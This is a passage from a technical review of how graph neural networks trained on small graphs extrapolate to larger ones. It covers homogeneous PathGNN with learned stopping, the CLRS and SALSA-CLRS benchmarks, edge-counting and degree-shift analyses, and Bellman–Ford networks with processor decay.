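Stacking such layers preserves the property, and so do the sum, mean and maximum. If F is the whole network and the true function f is also homogeneous, it follows that

$$|f(\lambda x) - F(\lambda x)| = \lambda\,|f(x) - F(x)|.$$

If a network is off by 0.1 on a route of length 5, multiplying every edge weight by ten increases the route's length to 50 and the error to 1. The error is 2% of the route's length in both cases.

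The softmax in PathGNN breaks the rule. Scores of 1 and 2 produce weights of 0.27 and 0.73, but scores of 10 and 20 give nearly all the weight to the larger one. Tang and colleagues therefore divide the scores by the difference between the largest and smallest before applying the softmax, which turns both pairs into 1 and 2.

Tang and colleagues prove that networks without biases can still approximate any continuous homogeneous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The absolute value of a number z is ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so such a network can compute the total magnitude of its inputs, |x|, and use b|x| where an ordinary network uses a bias b.

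Their Theorem 1 extends the error formula from single inputs to averages. It assumes that each test input is an input of the training kind multiplied by a factor λ drawn independently of that input. The average test error then equals the average of λ times the average error on unscaled inputs.

This assumption fits a change of units, such as from kilometres to miles, but not a larger graph, where distances grow and edge weights do not. The case for homogeneity on larger graphs therefore depends on experiments.

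Whether a task is homogeneous also doesn't affect how many steps it needs. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (Wang, Luo and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of all inputs within k edges of a node. The sum is homogeneous whether k is 1 or 1,000, and adding a known constant makes it non-homogeneous without changing the required reach. This supports treating the two faults separately.

### Success on lobster graphs

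For the largest tests, Tang and colleagues gave every edge the same weight and scored the network on finding the shortest path rather than its length. The network outputs only lengths, so a search program builds the path from them. At each node, starting from the source, the program gets the network's predicted distance to the target from every neighbouring node. It then moves to the neighbour whose prediction, plus the weight of the connecting edge, comes closest to the current node's prediction without exceeding it. The attempt succeeds if the resulting path has the correct length.

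The table gives success rates in percent. GCN and GAT are standard GNNs. GCN combines neighbours by a normalised average, and GAT combines them by attention. The first four networks have 30 layers each.

| Network | 20 nodes | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.6 | 25.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| GAT | 100 | 42.7 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| PathGNN | 100 | 62.9 | 20.1 | 10.3 | 1.6 |
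| PathGNN, homogeneous | 100 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 50.2 | 1.6 |
| PathGNN, homogeneous, learned stopping | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Limited reach can explain most of the decline of the plain 30-layer PathGNN on the three largest sizes. On a simple line, two randomly chosen nodes are within 60 edges of each other about 23% of the time at 500 nodes, 12% at 1,000 and 2.4% at 5,000. The measured success rates are 20.1%, 10.3% and 1.6%.

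The same argument makes it puzzling that the homogeneous 30-layer network succeeded about half the time at 500 and 1,000 nodes. The scoring may be part of the reason. A lobster has no cycles, so only one route connects any two nodes, and the search can find it from inaccurate lengths as long as they decrease in the right direction. A success rate of 100% therefore doesn't show that the predicted lengths are right. Lobsters also don't test the choice between competing routes, which is the purpose of the minimum in Bellman–Ford.

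Two other kinds of graph do test that choice, though only at 100 nodes. On planar graphs with random edge weights, the average relative error in the predicted length was 8.4% for the plain 30-layer network, 1.5% for the homogeneous one and 0.3% for the full model. On graphs that link each node to its nearest neighbours along a line, the errors were 16%, 7% and 3%.

### Which parts matter

Tang and colleagues changed one part of the full model at a time to see how much each part contributed, and tested each version on lobster graphs with 1,000 nodes.

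| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100 |
| Fixed count of 1,000 steps, shared layer | 91.7 |
| 30 separate layers, no iteration | 53.7 |
| ACT as the stopping rule | 52.7 |
| No homogeneity | 48.9 |
| GAT layer in place of PathGNN | 2.9 |
| GCN layer in place of PathGNN | 1.4 |

The figure of 53.7% is doubtful. In the paper's main results the same network scores 50.2% at 1,000 nodes and 53.7% at 500, so someone may have copied the wrong number. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

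Removing homogeneity halved the number of successes, even though every edge in these graphs has the same weight. The only magnitudes that can grow are those inside the network, such as accumulated distances. Homogeneity therefore also seems to help with larger graphs, for which Theorem 1 gives no guarantee.

Applying the same layer for a fixed 1,000 steps gives most of the benefit of iteration. Learned stopping adds the last eight points. It also reduces computation, because in the tests it took close to the minimum of d/2 steps. Tang and colleagues suspect that the fixed-count version accumulates errors during unnecessary steps.

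The choice of layer had by far the largest effect. Networks with a GCN or GAT layer almost always failed, even with the stopping rule and without biases. Those two remedies make a good update usable on larger graphs, but the update itself has to resemble a step of Bellman–Ford.

On lobster graphs with 100 nodes and random weights, the 30-layer PathGNN had a relative error of 0.29. The error was 0.27 with homogeneity alone, 0.09 with learned stopping alone, and 0.02 with both. A stack of 100 layers had an error of 0.13. The paper describes this as worse than 30 layers, but the error it reports is lower. One hundred layers are more than enough to span these graphs, so limited reach cannot explain the remaining error.

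None of these results include the variation across repeated training runs. A perfect score at 5,000 nodes proves that such a network can exist, but it is little evidence of how often training would produce one from different random starting weights.

### Edge weights up to 24

In a separate test, Tang and colleagues kept the graphs small and changed only the weights. The training weights were between 0.5 and 1.5. The test ranges were exactly 2, 4 and 16 times as large, so this experiment meets the assumption of Theorem 1. The table gives relative errors.

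| Network | 0.5–1.5 | 1–3 | 2–6 | 8–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathGNN, 30 layers | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| PathGNN, 30 layers, homogeneous | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| PathGNN, homogeneous, learned stopping | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The homogeneous 30-layer network behaves as the proof predicts. The full model starts with a smaller error but loses accuracy as the weights grow, because the sigmoid in its stopping rule is not homogeneous. For example, a sigmoid input of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.62. If all the states become 16 times larger, the input becomes 8 and the confidence 0.9997, so the network may stop at a different step even though the graph has the same shape. The stopping rule helps with depth but partly undoes the benefit of homogeneity for large weights. Even so, the full model's error of 0.08 is still far below the ordinary network's 0.54.

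### Tasks outside the design

Homogeneity helps only when the true answer scales with the input, and the number of connected components in a graph does not change when the numbers on its nodes double. To count components, Tang and colleagues kept the biases in the input and output layers and gave each node its own stopping rule, since components of different sizes need different numbers of steps. On lobster-shaped components with 500 nodes in total, accuracy was 77.2% for the 30-layer PathGNN and 96.1% with learned stopping. Adding homogeneity made little difference, giving 97.5% according to the main text and 95.4% according to the appendix.

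The same pattern appears when networks learn to simulate a row of colliding balls, with fewer than 34 balls in training and 100 in testing. Learned stopping cut the mean squared error from 27.67 to 1.68. Adding homogeneity raised it to 2.01, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the fact that the motion to be predicted is not a homogeneous function of the inputs.

Learned stopping does not improve accuracy on shallow graphs. The paper's Erdős–Rényi graphs use an edge probability of 1/2, and at 100 nodes nearly all of them have diameter 2. On these, the plain 30-layer PathGNN had a relative error of 0.0003 and the full model 0.0007. Shortest-path tests on these graphs alone would not have shown any benefit from a stopping rule.

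The choice of tasks is another limit. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that most of the experiments in Tang and colleagues' paper were closely related to shortest paths, while PathGNN was already biased towards Bellman–Ford. The area chair, who recommended accepting the paper, also wanted less closely related problems. In the image-navigation test, for example, the task is to find a shortest route across a grid with obstacles. After training on 16 × 16 images, the full model reached 91.7% on 33 × 33 images, compared with 65.1% for the 30-layer PathGNN.

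### Later work on stopping and reuse

No other group appears to have published a replication of the 5,000-node result. Later research has tested parts of the approach in other settings.

Wang and colleagues count Tang's network among "looped GNNs", their name for GNNs with a shared processor. They trained such networks on graphs of 100 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 20,000 nodes. In their synthetic tasks, every node repeatedly mixes its neighbours' values with a fixed input of its own. When a network learned to produce the final answer at every step, the best number of steps on larger graphs stayed at the training depth, and running longer increased the error. The best number of steps grew with the graph for networks that learned the correct intermediate result at each step, but on the task that needed the most steps, it levelled off at about 2.5 times the training depth.

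These results make it more remarkable that Tang's network ran for thousands of steps after training on final answers alone. PathGNN's design is probably a reason, since it leaves little room to learn anything other than a Bellman–Ford step. The comparison is loose, however, because confidence scores determine which steps count towards the answer in Tang's training, while Wang and colleagues had no learned stopping rule. They used labelled validation graphs of each test size to help choose the number of steps.

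Much of the research on graph algorithms has avoided the stopping problem. As *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) points out, the CLRS benchmark uses the reference algorithm's step count as an input. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) suggests stopping without a trained rule, either when the solution no longer changes, as Bellman–Ford can, or at a known upper limit on steps, such as the graph's diameter. The networks in *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning* (Georgiev, Buffelli and colleagues, 2024) solve directly for the state that another step would leave unchanged, so they need no step count in training or testing.

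Some recent evidence for learned stopping comes from outside graph problems. *PAR* (2026) describes looped networks that track the arrangement of five items through a sequence of swaps. After training on sequences of at most 32 swaps, the networks were 92.9% accurate on 512 swaps with a learned stopping rule, only slightly below the 93.2% they reached when given the correct number of steps. However, accuracy varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 16 points.

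Research on shortest paths since 2020 has also produced a guarantee that a network will work on larger graphs. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) gives conditions on training under which a network must learn the Bellman–Ford algorithm, and so works on graphs of any size.

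## The CLRS benchmarks: trained on 16 nodes, tested on 64 and more

Tang and colleagues chose their own graphs, sizes and measure of success, as did most groups working on learned algorithms before 2022. This made it hard to tell whether one network extrapolated better than another or just had an easier test. Shared benchmarks partly solved this problem, and also showed that a graph with four times as many nodes can be harder for several reasons.

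### From 20 nodes to 100

Veličković and colleagues established the practice of training on small graphs and testing on larger ones in 2019, with experiments on BFS and Bellman–Ford. They wanted networks to learn algorithms that work on graphs of any size, as a programmer expects of an algorithm checked by hand on a few small graphs. They trained on 100 graphs with 20 nodes from each of seven kinds, including ladders, grids, trees and Erdős–Rényi graphs, and tested on five new graphs of each kind at 20, 50 and 100 nodes.

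The table compares the three simple aggregations with an attention network (GAT) and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the graph as a list of edges. The BFS scores are for the final step.

| Network | BFS correct (%), 20 nodes | 50 | 100 | Squared distance error, 20 nodes | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.238 |
| Mean | 100 | 57.9 | 21.4 | 0.021 | 23.7 | 91.6 |
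| Sum | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 0.156 | 4.7 | ∞ |
| GAT | 99.9 | 100 | 99.97 | 43.5 | 123 | 184 |
| LSTM | 82.3 | 91.5 | 63.4 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 74.4 |

Repeated multiplication by the degree would produce the infinite error for the sum, and Veličković and colleagues also attribute that error to exploding messages. They suggest that the mean did badly on BFS because the network used most of its capacity on distances. The dilution described earlier would also make the mean do badly there.

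On BFS, GAT was about as accurate as the maximum at the final step, but averaged over all steps at 100 nodes, its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 99.9% for the maximum. GAT therefore often reached the right answer through wrong intermediate results. Even the maximum computed distances inaccurately. Its squared error of 0.238 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5, on graphs whose edge weights lie between 0.2 and 1.

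The kind of training graph mattered as well as its size. A network with max aggregation, trained only on 20-node Erdős–Rényi graphs, found the right predecessor for 93.9% of nodes on 100-node Erdős–Rényi graphs but only 65.9% on ladders. The same kind of network, trained only on trees, scored 92.6% on ladders and 64.0% on graphs made of four dense communities.

The ratio between test size and training size is also a poor guide to difficulty. When a network trained on 20-node graphs was tested on 100 nodes, its predecessor accuracy fell to 88.8%, but a network trained at 100 nodes still scored 96.3% at 1,000. This is probably because 100-node graphs already contain longer paths and a wider range of degrees, so the larger test graphs differ less from the training graphs.

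### Thirty algorithms from one textbook

CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. For the benchmark, Veličković and colleagues considered 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept 30. Twelve of these work on graphs, and the rest include algorithms for sorting, string search and geometry. The benchmark represents every problem as a graph. A list to be sorted, for example, becomes a set of nodes, one per item.

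The benchmark leaves out tasks with numerical answers because the scores would depend on how each network represents numbers. Shortest-path networks therefore output a pointer from each node to its predecessor, and distances appear only as hints. A network can get a perfect score with inaccurate distances if it still ranks the candidate routes correctly. Errors in magnitude therefore affect benchmark scores less than they affected the distance errors measured in 2019.

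The standard training set has 1,000 examples with 16 nodes, and the test set has 32 examples with 64 nodes. Most of the graphs are Erdős–Rényi graphs with an edge probability of 1/2. Their degrees rise with size, but their diameter stays near 2, so BFS finishes in about two steps at either size. Depth-first search (DFS), which follows one branch to its end before going back, handles nodes one at a time and needs about four times as many steps at 64 nodes as at 16.

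A message-passing network with max aggregation scored above 90% on nearly every task at 16 nodes but averaged only 51% at 64. The best of the five baselines at 64 nodes, the pointer graph network (PGN), averaged 52%. The PGN sends messages only along edges that the input or the hints mark as relevant, whereas the message-passing baseline connects every pair of nodes.

*A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) raised the average to 76% with a network called Triplet-GMPNN. The table gives the 64-node scores on the twelve graph algorithms. For pointers, the score is the percentage correct.

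| Algorithm | What it finds | Best first baseline | Triplet-GMPNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | nodes in order of distance | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| DAG shortest paths | shortest paths in a directed graph without cycles | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Bellman–Ford | shortest paths from one source | 93.0 | 97.4 |
| Dijkstra | the same paths, settling one node at a time | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| Bridges | edges whose removal splits a connected part of the graph | 72.7 | 94.0 |
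| Kruskal | the lightest tree joining all nodes | 71.0 | 89.8 |
| Articulation points | nodes whose removal splits a connected part | 50.9 | 88.3 |
| Topological sort | an order in which every edge points forward | 60.5 | 87.3 |
| Prim | the same tree as Kruskal, grown from one node | 69.1 | 86.4 |
| Floyd–Warshall | shortest paths between all pairs | 28.8 | 48.5 |
| DFS | nodes in depth-first order | 13.4 | 47.8 |
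| Strongly connected components | groups of nodes that can all reach one another | 24.4 | 43.4 |

The worst results overall were on non-graph problems. Triplet-GMPNN scored 0.5% on Quickselect (which finds an item of a given rank in a list), 19.5% on the Knuth–Morris–Pratt string search and 31% on Heapsort.

Veličković and colleagues noticed that the first baselines did best on algorithms whose number of steps grows more slowly than the input. The scores for BFS and DFS, at opposite ends of the table, fit this pattern. The number of steps cannot fully explain the results, though, because Triplet-GMPNN scored 96% on Dijkstra's algorithm, which, like DFS, handles nodes one at a time.

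### What raised the average to 76%

The first baselines relied on true hints for part of their training, because the loss otherwise tended to grow without limit when the hints contained numbers. Ibarz and colleagues controlled this by limiting the size of each training update and starting the encoders for numerical hints with smaller weights. The network could then rely entirely on its own predictions during training, as it must at test time. When they removed their improvements one after another from a network trained on all 30 algorithms, bringing back the true hints hurt performance the most.

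They also varied the training graphs, using sizes from 4 to 16 nodes and edge probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 for most graph algorithms, and generated new examples throughout training. The network therefore trained on many more combinations of size, degree and path length, but not on graphs larger than 16 nodes.

Two changes affected the processor. The first was a gate similar to the one in a GRU. It starts out replacing only about 5% of the old state at each step, which suits algorithms that change a few nodes at a time and leave the others alone. The second was a set of messages about triplets of nodes, designed for algorithms such as Floyd–Warshall, which updates the distance between i and j by

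$$d_{ij} \leftarrow \min_k \,(d_{ik} + d_{kj}).$$

An ordinary GNN stores its results in nodes, so it has no natural place for a value that belongs to a pair of nodes. Triplet-GMPNN computes a small vector for every triplet (i, j, k), takes the maximum over k and stores the result on the pair (i, j). This closely matches the structure of Floyd–Warshall, but the score on that algorithm rose only from 29% to 49%, so failure evidently has other causes besides a poor match between network and algorithm.

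Ibarz and colleagues also trained a single processor on all 30 algorithms, with separate encoders and decoders for each, and on average it matched the networks trained on one algorithm each. Triplets take a lot of computation on large graphs, because there are 4,096 of them at 16 nodes, 262,144 at 64 and about 4 billion at 1,600.

### From 64 nodes to 1,600

Minder and colleagues avoided this problem in SALSA-CLRS by sending messages only along the edges of sparse graphs. One of their neural networks could run BFS on graphs of 32,768 nodes with less than 8 GB of graphics memory. They kept four CLRS tasks and added two from distributed computing, in which each node of a computer network acts on messages from its neighbours. One new task is to find a maximal independent set, a set of nodes with no edges between them that would gain an edge if any other node were added. The other is to compute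 a node's eccentricity, its distance to the farthest node.

Training graphs had at most 16 nodes and test graphs up to 1,600. For most tasks, Minder and colleagues reported both the share of nodes predicted correctly and the share of graphs with every node correct. The table shows both for their PGN on Erdős–Rényi graphs, as percentages averaged over five training runs. The spanning-tree task uses Prim's algorithm to find the heaviest tree instead of the lightest.

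| Task and measure | 16 nodes | 80 | 160 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS, nodes | 100 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| BFS, whole graphs | 100 | 88.7 | 54.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dijkstra, nodes | 99.6 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| Dijkstra, whole graphs | 94.6 | 37.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanning tree, nodes | 97.3 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 75.7 | 71.9 |
| Spanning tree, whole graphs | 79.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
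| DFS, nodes | 74.2 | 41.2 | 29.9 | 27.8 | 25.8 |
| DFS, whole graphs | 18.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two BFS rows are consistent with each other if the errors are scattered. If each of 160 nodes is correct with probability 0.995, independently of the others, the whole graph is correct 45% of the time, close to the measured 55%. At 1,600 nodes, a network would need about 99.96% accuracy per node to get half of the graphs right. Whole-graph accuracy therefore falls with size even if accuracy per node stays the same, and node accuracy can be high even when almost every answer contains a mistake.

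Some of the BFS errors may also be harmless in practice. A node often has several neighbours tied for closest to the source, but the benchmark accepts only one as its parent, breaking ties by position number. A network that picks another of the tied neighbours has still found a shortest path.

Eccentricity is the only SALSA-CLRS task whose answer is a number. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, where the answer grows slowly with graph size, PGN's rounded output was right every time up to 800 nodes and 65% of the time at 1,600. On the deeper Delaunay graphs, it was right 77% of the time at 160 nodes and never at 800. Minder and colleagues suggest that results on this task are poor partly because models must output larger numbers than they did in training.

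*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) writes out the steps of the benchmark's 30 algorithms as text, so that language models can learn to continue them. Larger graphs make the text longer. A list of the edges in an Erdős–Rényi graph with an edge probability of 1/2 has about 60 entries at 16 nodes and about 1,000 at 64.

### A network that miscounts edges

Scores on larger graphs don't show which of the changes caused the errors. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, give an example simple enough to solve by hand. The task is to count the edges of a graph. Every node starts with the number 1, and the network performs one round of message passing with sum aggregation and adds up the results. With learned weights w₁ for the node itself and w₂ for its neighbours, and a constant b, the output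 for a graph of n nodes and m edges is

$$n(w_1 + b) + 2m\,w_2,$$

because each edge contributes a message at both of its ends. With w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ = 1/2, the output is m for every graph.

Now suppose every node in the training graphs has degree 4. Then m = 2n, and the network makes no training errors whenever

$$w_1 + b + 4w_2 = 2.$$

Infinitely many combinations of weights satisfy this, and gradient descent with small steps finds the one closest to where it starts. From w₁ = 0.5, b = 0 and w₂ = 0.15, it ends at w₁ = 0.55, b = 0.05 and w₂ = 0.35. The network then outputs 0.6n + 0.7m, which is correct for 20 nodes and 40 edges, and for 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges. For a graph with 100 nodes of degree 16, and therefore 800 edges, it outputs 620.

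The network is right on graphs of any size as long as the average degree stays at 4. Larger graphs cause errors only if their average degree is different, as in Erdős–Rényi graphs with a fixed edge probability. Yehudai and colleagues show that when the ratio of nodes to edges is fixed, training from random starting weights reaches the general solution with probability zero. Favouring small weights, a standard precaution against overfitting, does not solve the problem. In this example, the smallest weights that fit the training graphs give 733 edges instead of 800. Training on graphs with different average degrees solves the problem, because only the general solution fits them all.

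To extend the argument to deeper networks, Yehudai and colleagues define the d-pattern of a node, which describes all the information a GNN can gather about the node's surroundings in d rounds. If all nodes start with the same features, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern adds the degrees of its neighbours. A d-layer GNN always gives the same output for nodes with the same d-pattern. With a few extra layers, a GNN can also be given weights that produce any desired output for each pattern in a finite set. So if every large graph contains a pattern that never occurs in training, some weights solve the task perfectly on the training graphs but make arbitrarily large errors on the large ones.

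The theorem shows that such weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Yehudai and colleagues tested whether it does by training one network to copy the outputs of another with random weights, which guaranteed that a solution for all sizes existed. They trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3. On graphs of up to 150 nodes with the same edge probability, the errors increased with size. When the researchers lowered the probability to keep the average degree constant, the network extrapolated much better. At 100 nodes, the error was smallest with a probability of 0.15, which gives about the same average degree as in training.

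They also tested the homogeneous networks of Tang and colleagues on seven sets of molecular and social graphs, training on the smaller graphs and testing on the largest. Average accuracy on the large graphs was 63.8%, compared with 63.5% for an ordinary network. Another method, which first trained the network to describe local patterns in both small and large graphs, reached 67.5%. Homogeneity controls the scale of a network's output, but it cannot train the network to handle unfamiliar patterns.

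Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, object that local patterns explain little about learned algorithms. The algorithms often run for so many steps that a node's surroundings include the entire graph. Every larger graph then contains unseen patterns, so the theorem gives no way to tell easy cases from hard ones. The edge-counting example still matters for algorithms because a processor combines messages from neighbours at every step.

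### More nodes, higher degrees and shifted positions

Mahdavi and colleagues separated the effects of size and degree with random regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same degree. In one test, the degree stayed at 4 while the number of nodes rose from 16 in training to 32 in testing. In another, all graphs had 32 nodes, and the degree rose from 4 in training to 8 in testing. In a third, both rose, from 16 nodes of degree 4 to 32 nodes of degree 8. The networks used max aggregation and trained on 100,000 graphs without hints. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counted per node when the answer consists of pointers.

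| Algorithm | More nodes | Higher degree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Bellman–Ford | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Topological sort | 93.8 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| DFS | 81.8 | 98.9 | 74.6 |
| Prim | 95.3 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.5 | 52.0 | 63.8 |
| Kruskal | 61.7 | 51.7 | 49.8 |

Accuracy on DFS falls mainly when graphs have more nodes, while accuracy on Prim's algorithm falls more when nodes have higher degrees. For Prim, the share of fully correct graphs was 53% with more nodes and 4% with higher degrees. One possible reason is that the typical value of a maximum or minimum changes with the number of neighbours, even though a maximum does not grow in proportion to that number. If edge weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lightest edge has an average weight of 0.20 at a node of degree 4 and 0.11 at a node of degree 8.

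These tests provide little evidence about how models handle greater depth, because doubling the number of nodes in a random graph of degree 4 lengthens the typical path by less than one edge.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that the position numbers CLRS gives to nodes, which are separate from the graph itself, also change between training and test. DFS uses these numbers to decide which neighbour to visit first. They are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so consecutive nodes differ by 1/16 in training and by 1/64 in the test. To isolate the effect, the researchers took a network that ran DFS perfectly on 16-node graphs and tested it on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. The network failed, even though the graph was no larger than in training, because its position numbers were all below 0.25.

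To fix this, they replaced the evenly spaced numbers with sorted random ones in about half of the training examples, so that the network had to learn to compare positions instead of relying on fixed gaps. At 64 nodes, accuracy rose from 25% to 32% on DFS and from 81% to 92% on finding the best order for multiplying a chain of matrices. Ibarz and colleagues introduced random positions at about the same time.

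Training on more graphs of the same size was even simpler and helped more. Mahdavi and colleagues trained on 100,000 graphs of 16 nodes instead of 1,000 and kept the test graphs the same. The average score over 24 distinct tasks rose from 60.9% to 69.2%. Random positions then added 1.9 points, and combining two kinds of processor added 3.2. Part of the apparent failure on larger graphs therefore came from having too few small graphs in training. With 1,000 examples, a network can fit the training data with rules that more examples of the same size would contradict.

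### Hints that hurt and hints that help

Hints often lowered the scores, even though they should also rule out wrong procedures. In a comparison by Mahdavi and colleagues, the fully connected message-passing baseline averaged 51% with hints and 60% without them, and did better without them on 22 of the 30 algorithms. Minder and colleagues found a similar effect for Dijkstra's algorithm. At 80 nodes, their PGN completely solved 38% of Erdős–Rényi graphs without hints and 3% with them.

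Minder and colleagues point to causal regularisation, which Bevilacqua and colleagues introduced in 2023, as evidence that hints improve extrapolation when the training uses them well. The method relies on many different inputs leading to the same next step. On the five-node example graph, BFS reaches a and b in its first step, and attaching fifty more nodes to d does not change that step at the original five nodes. Training uses pairs of inputs that share a next step and penalises the network for representing that step differently. This discourages the network from relying on irrelevant details, such as the number of nodes far from the source.

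Building such pairs requires knowing which changes to the input leave the algorithm's next step unchanged. The method also doesn't directly address states that appear only after many steps, since the shared steps come from short runs.

### Equal scores at 16 nodes, different scores at 64

Researchers usually choose the trained network with the highest accuracy on validation data. In CLRS, the validation graphs are the same size as the training graphs, and many networks score close to 100% on them. All the architectures that Mahdavi and colleagues compared on articulation points had perfect accuracy at 16 nodes, but their accuracy at 64 nodes ranged from 69% to 88%. On the matrix task, networks with the same starting weights all reached 99.5% at the training size, but on larger inputs some scored about 60% and others about 80%.

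Small differences between published averages are hard to interpret because scores can vary widely between training runs. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) reports an average of 68% for five runs of Triplet-GMPNN on articulation points, with a standard deviation of 34 points. The standard error of that average is about 15 points. Ibarz and colleagues had reported 88% from ten runs. Bellman–Ford looks much more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but the standard deviation rose to 32 points with processor decay, a method that shrinks hidden states.

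CLRS also makes the task easier by giving the network the correct number of steps. The 2019 networks had to predict when to stop, and with max aggregation those predictions were 97.8% accurate per step at 100 nodes.

A high score at 64 nodes can also come from a shortcut. One of the networks trained by Mahdavi and colleagues scored 98.7% on Bridges. In the benchmark's graphs, nearly all bridges lie on chains of nodes that hang off a densely connected part, so a network can find them without checking whether removing an edge would split the graph. To test for this, the researchers built 1,000 pairs of graphs, with two dense communities in each graph. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the communities and was a bridge. The other graph had a second edge between the communities, so the first was no longer a bridge. The network classified the first edge correctly in both graphs for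 only seven pairs (0.7%), compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

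## A Bellman–Ford network that fails on long distances

Networks in the CLRS benchmark score above 90% on Bellman–Ford at 64 nodes, leaving few enough errors to study closely. In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Vladimir Mirjanić, Razvan Pascanu and Petar Veličković found that a simple network confused routes of similar length and failed on distances larger than those in its training. They proposed replacing the maximum with a softmax-weighted average to handle similar routes, and gradually shrinking the hidden states to handle large distances. Both remedies can cause new problems on larger graphs.

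### A processor with one non-linear operation

Mirjanić and colleagues took the pointer graph network from the CLRS baselines and removed every ReLU. The only non-linear operation left in the processor, which they call LinearPGN, is the maximum over incoming messages. With the signs flipped, that is enough for Bellman–Ford:

$$d_v \leftarrow -\max_u \big(-d_u - w_{uv}\big)$$

This network's hidden states have 128 entries each, but three directions account for 96.4% of their variation across steps and graphs. If the states varied equally in all directions, any three would account for 2.3%.

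The hidden states also reflect changes to the weights that don't affect Bellman–Ford's choices. One such change multiplies every weight by the same factor, which moved the hidden states along a single curve. Another gives each node u a number h(u) and replaces each weight w(u, v) with w(u, v) + h(u) − h(v). The added terms cancel along a route except at its two ends, so all routes between the same two nodes change in length by the same amount. The hidden states of graphs that differ only in this way clustered together.

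To find out what the network had learned, the researchers compared its answers with those of three faulty versions of Bellman–Ford. One compared single edge weights instead of whole distances, one scaled distances by a constant, and one added noise. The network's answers matched those of the correct algorithm more often than those of any faulty version. For only about 1% of nodes did the network never find the right predecessor at any step. In nearly all its errors, it had found the right predecessor at an earlier step and then replaced it with a wrong one. Bellman–Ford doesn't make this mistake, since it keeps a node's predecessor once it has found the true distance.

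The reversals typically happened when two routes had similar lengths. In one ten-node graph, a Triplet-GMPNN had the right predecessor for every node it had reached, then changed three of those predecessors to wrong ones in the last step. In those three cases, the two candidate distances differed by only 0.04 to 0.09.

### Rescaling the weights

The network failed on long distances when the test graphs were sparser than the training graphs. It was trained on random graphs with an average edge probability of 0.5 and weights between 0 and 1. When the edge probability in the test fell to 0.25, accuracy dropped from 93% to 87%.

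In a sparser graph, nodes have fewer neighbours, shortest routes have more edges, the algorithm needs more steps, and distances are larger. To isolate the effect of the larger distances, Mirjanić and colleagues multiplied all the weights in the sparse graphs by a factor below 1. Accuracy returned to its earlier level.

Rescaling changes only the magnitude of the edge weights. The rescaled graphs were as sparse as before and needed as many steps, so neither sparsity nor the number of steps can explain the drop on its own. The paper concludes that the network could not handle paths longer than those it had seen, and "longer" must refer here to total weight, not number of edges.

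The paper reports that the average distance between nodes rises more than sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.1, when the edge probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Halving the number of edges in a well-connected random graph should only about double the distances, so the two averages may come from graphs of different sizes. The rescaling result does not depend on these averages.

The errors also became more common with distance. The network could not correctly reproduce distances above 1. Its error rate rose steadily for predicted distances between 0.75 and 1.5, and every node with a predicted distance above 1.5 had the wrong predecessor. Choosing a bad route can itself raise the predicted distance, so that last figure probably exaggerates the effect, but errors also increased with the true distance.

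This network's dependence on scale is a little surprising, because a processor built only from a maximum and linear maps without constants is homogeneous. One likely reason is that some inputs, such as the marker on the source, stay the same size when the weights shrink. Any constants in the linear layers would have a similar effect.

Rescaling could itself be a remedy, since a user can divide the weights by some factor and multiply the resulting distances by the same factor. But the user would need a rough idea of the distances in advance, and could not shrink the weights too far, because the network represents a missing edge by a weight of 0 and may behave unpredictably when real weights are close to 0.

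### Multiplying the state by 0.9

Processor decay is meant to keep values in range without such knowledge. After every step, it multiplies each hidden state by a constant, which Mirjanić and colleagues set to 0.9. A value slightly outside the training range then returns to it within a few steps.

The factor compounds over long runs. A state's initial contents shrink to 59% after 5 steps, 19% after 16 and about 0.1% after 64, unless the network renews them. Decay also compresses large distances. If a state stores the distance directly and every edge has weight 0.5, each step computes 0.9 × (d + 0.5), which can never exceed 4.5. A route of 50 edges gets 4.48 and a route of 100 edges gets 4.50, although the true distances are 25 and 50.

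Decay can even make the longer of two routes look shorter. A single edge of weight 0.96 becomes 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864, while two edges of weight 0.5, with a true total length of 1, become 0.9 × (0.45 + 0.5) = 0.855. A network trained with decay can learn to compensate, for instance by enlarging its states by the same factor, but then the decay no longer limits their growth.

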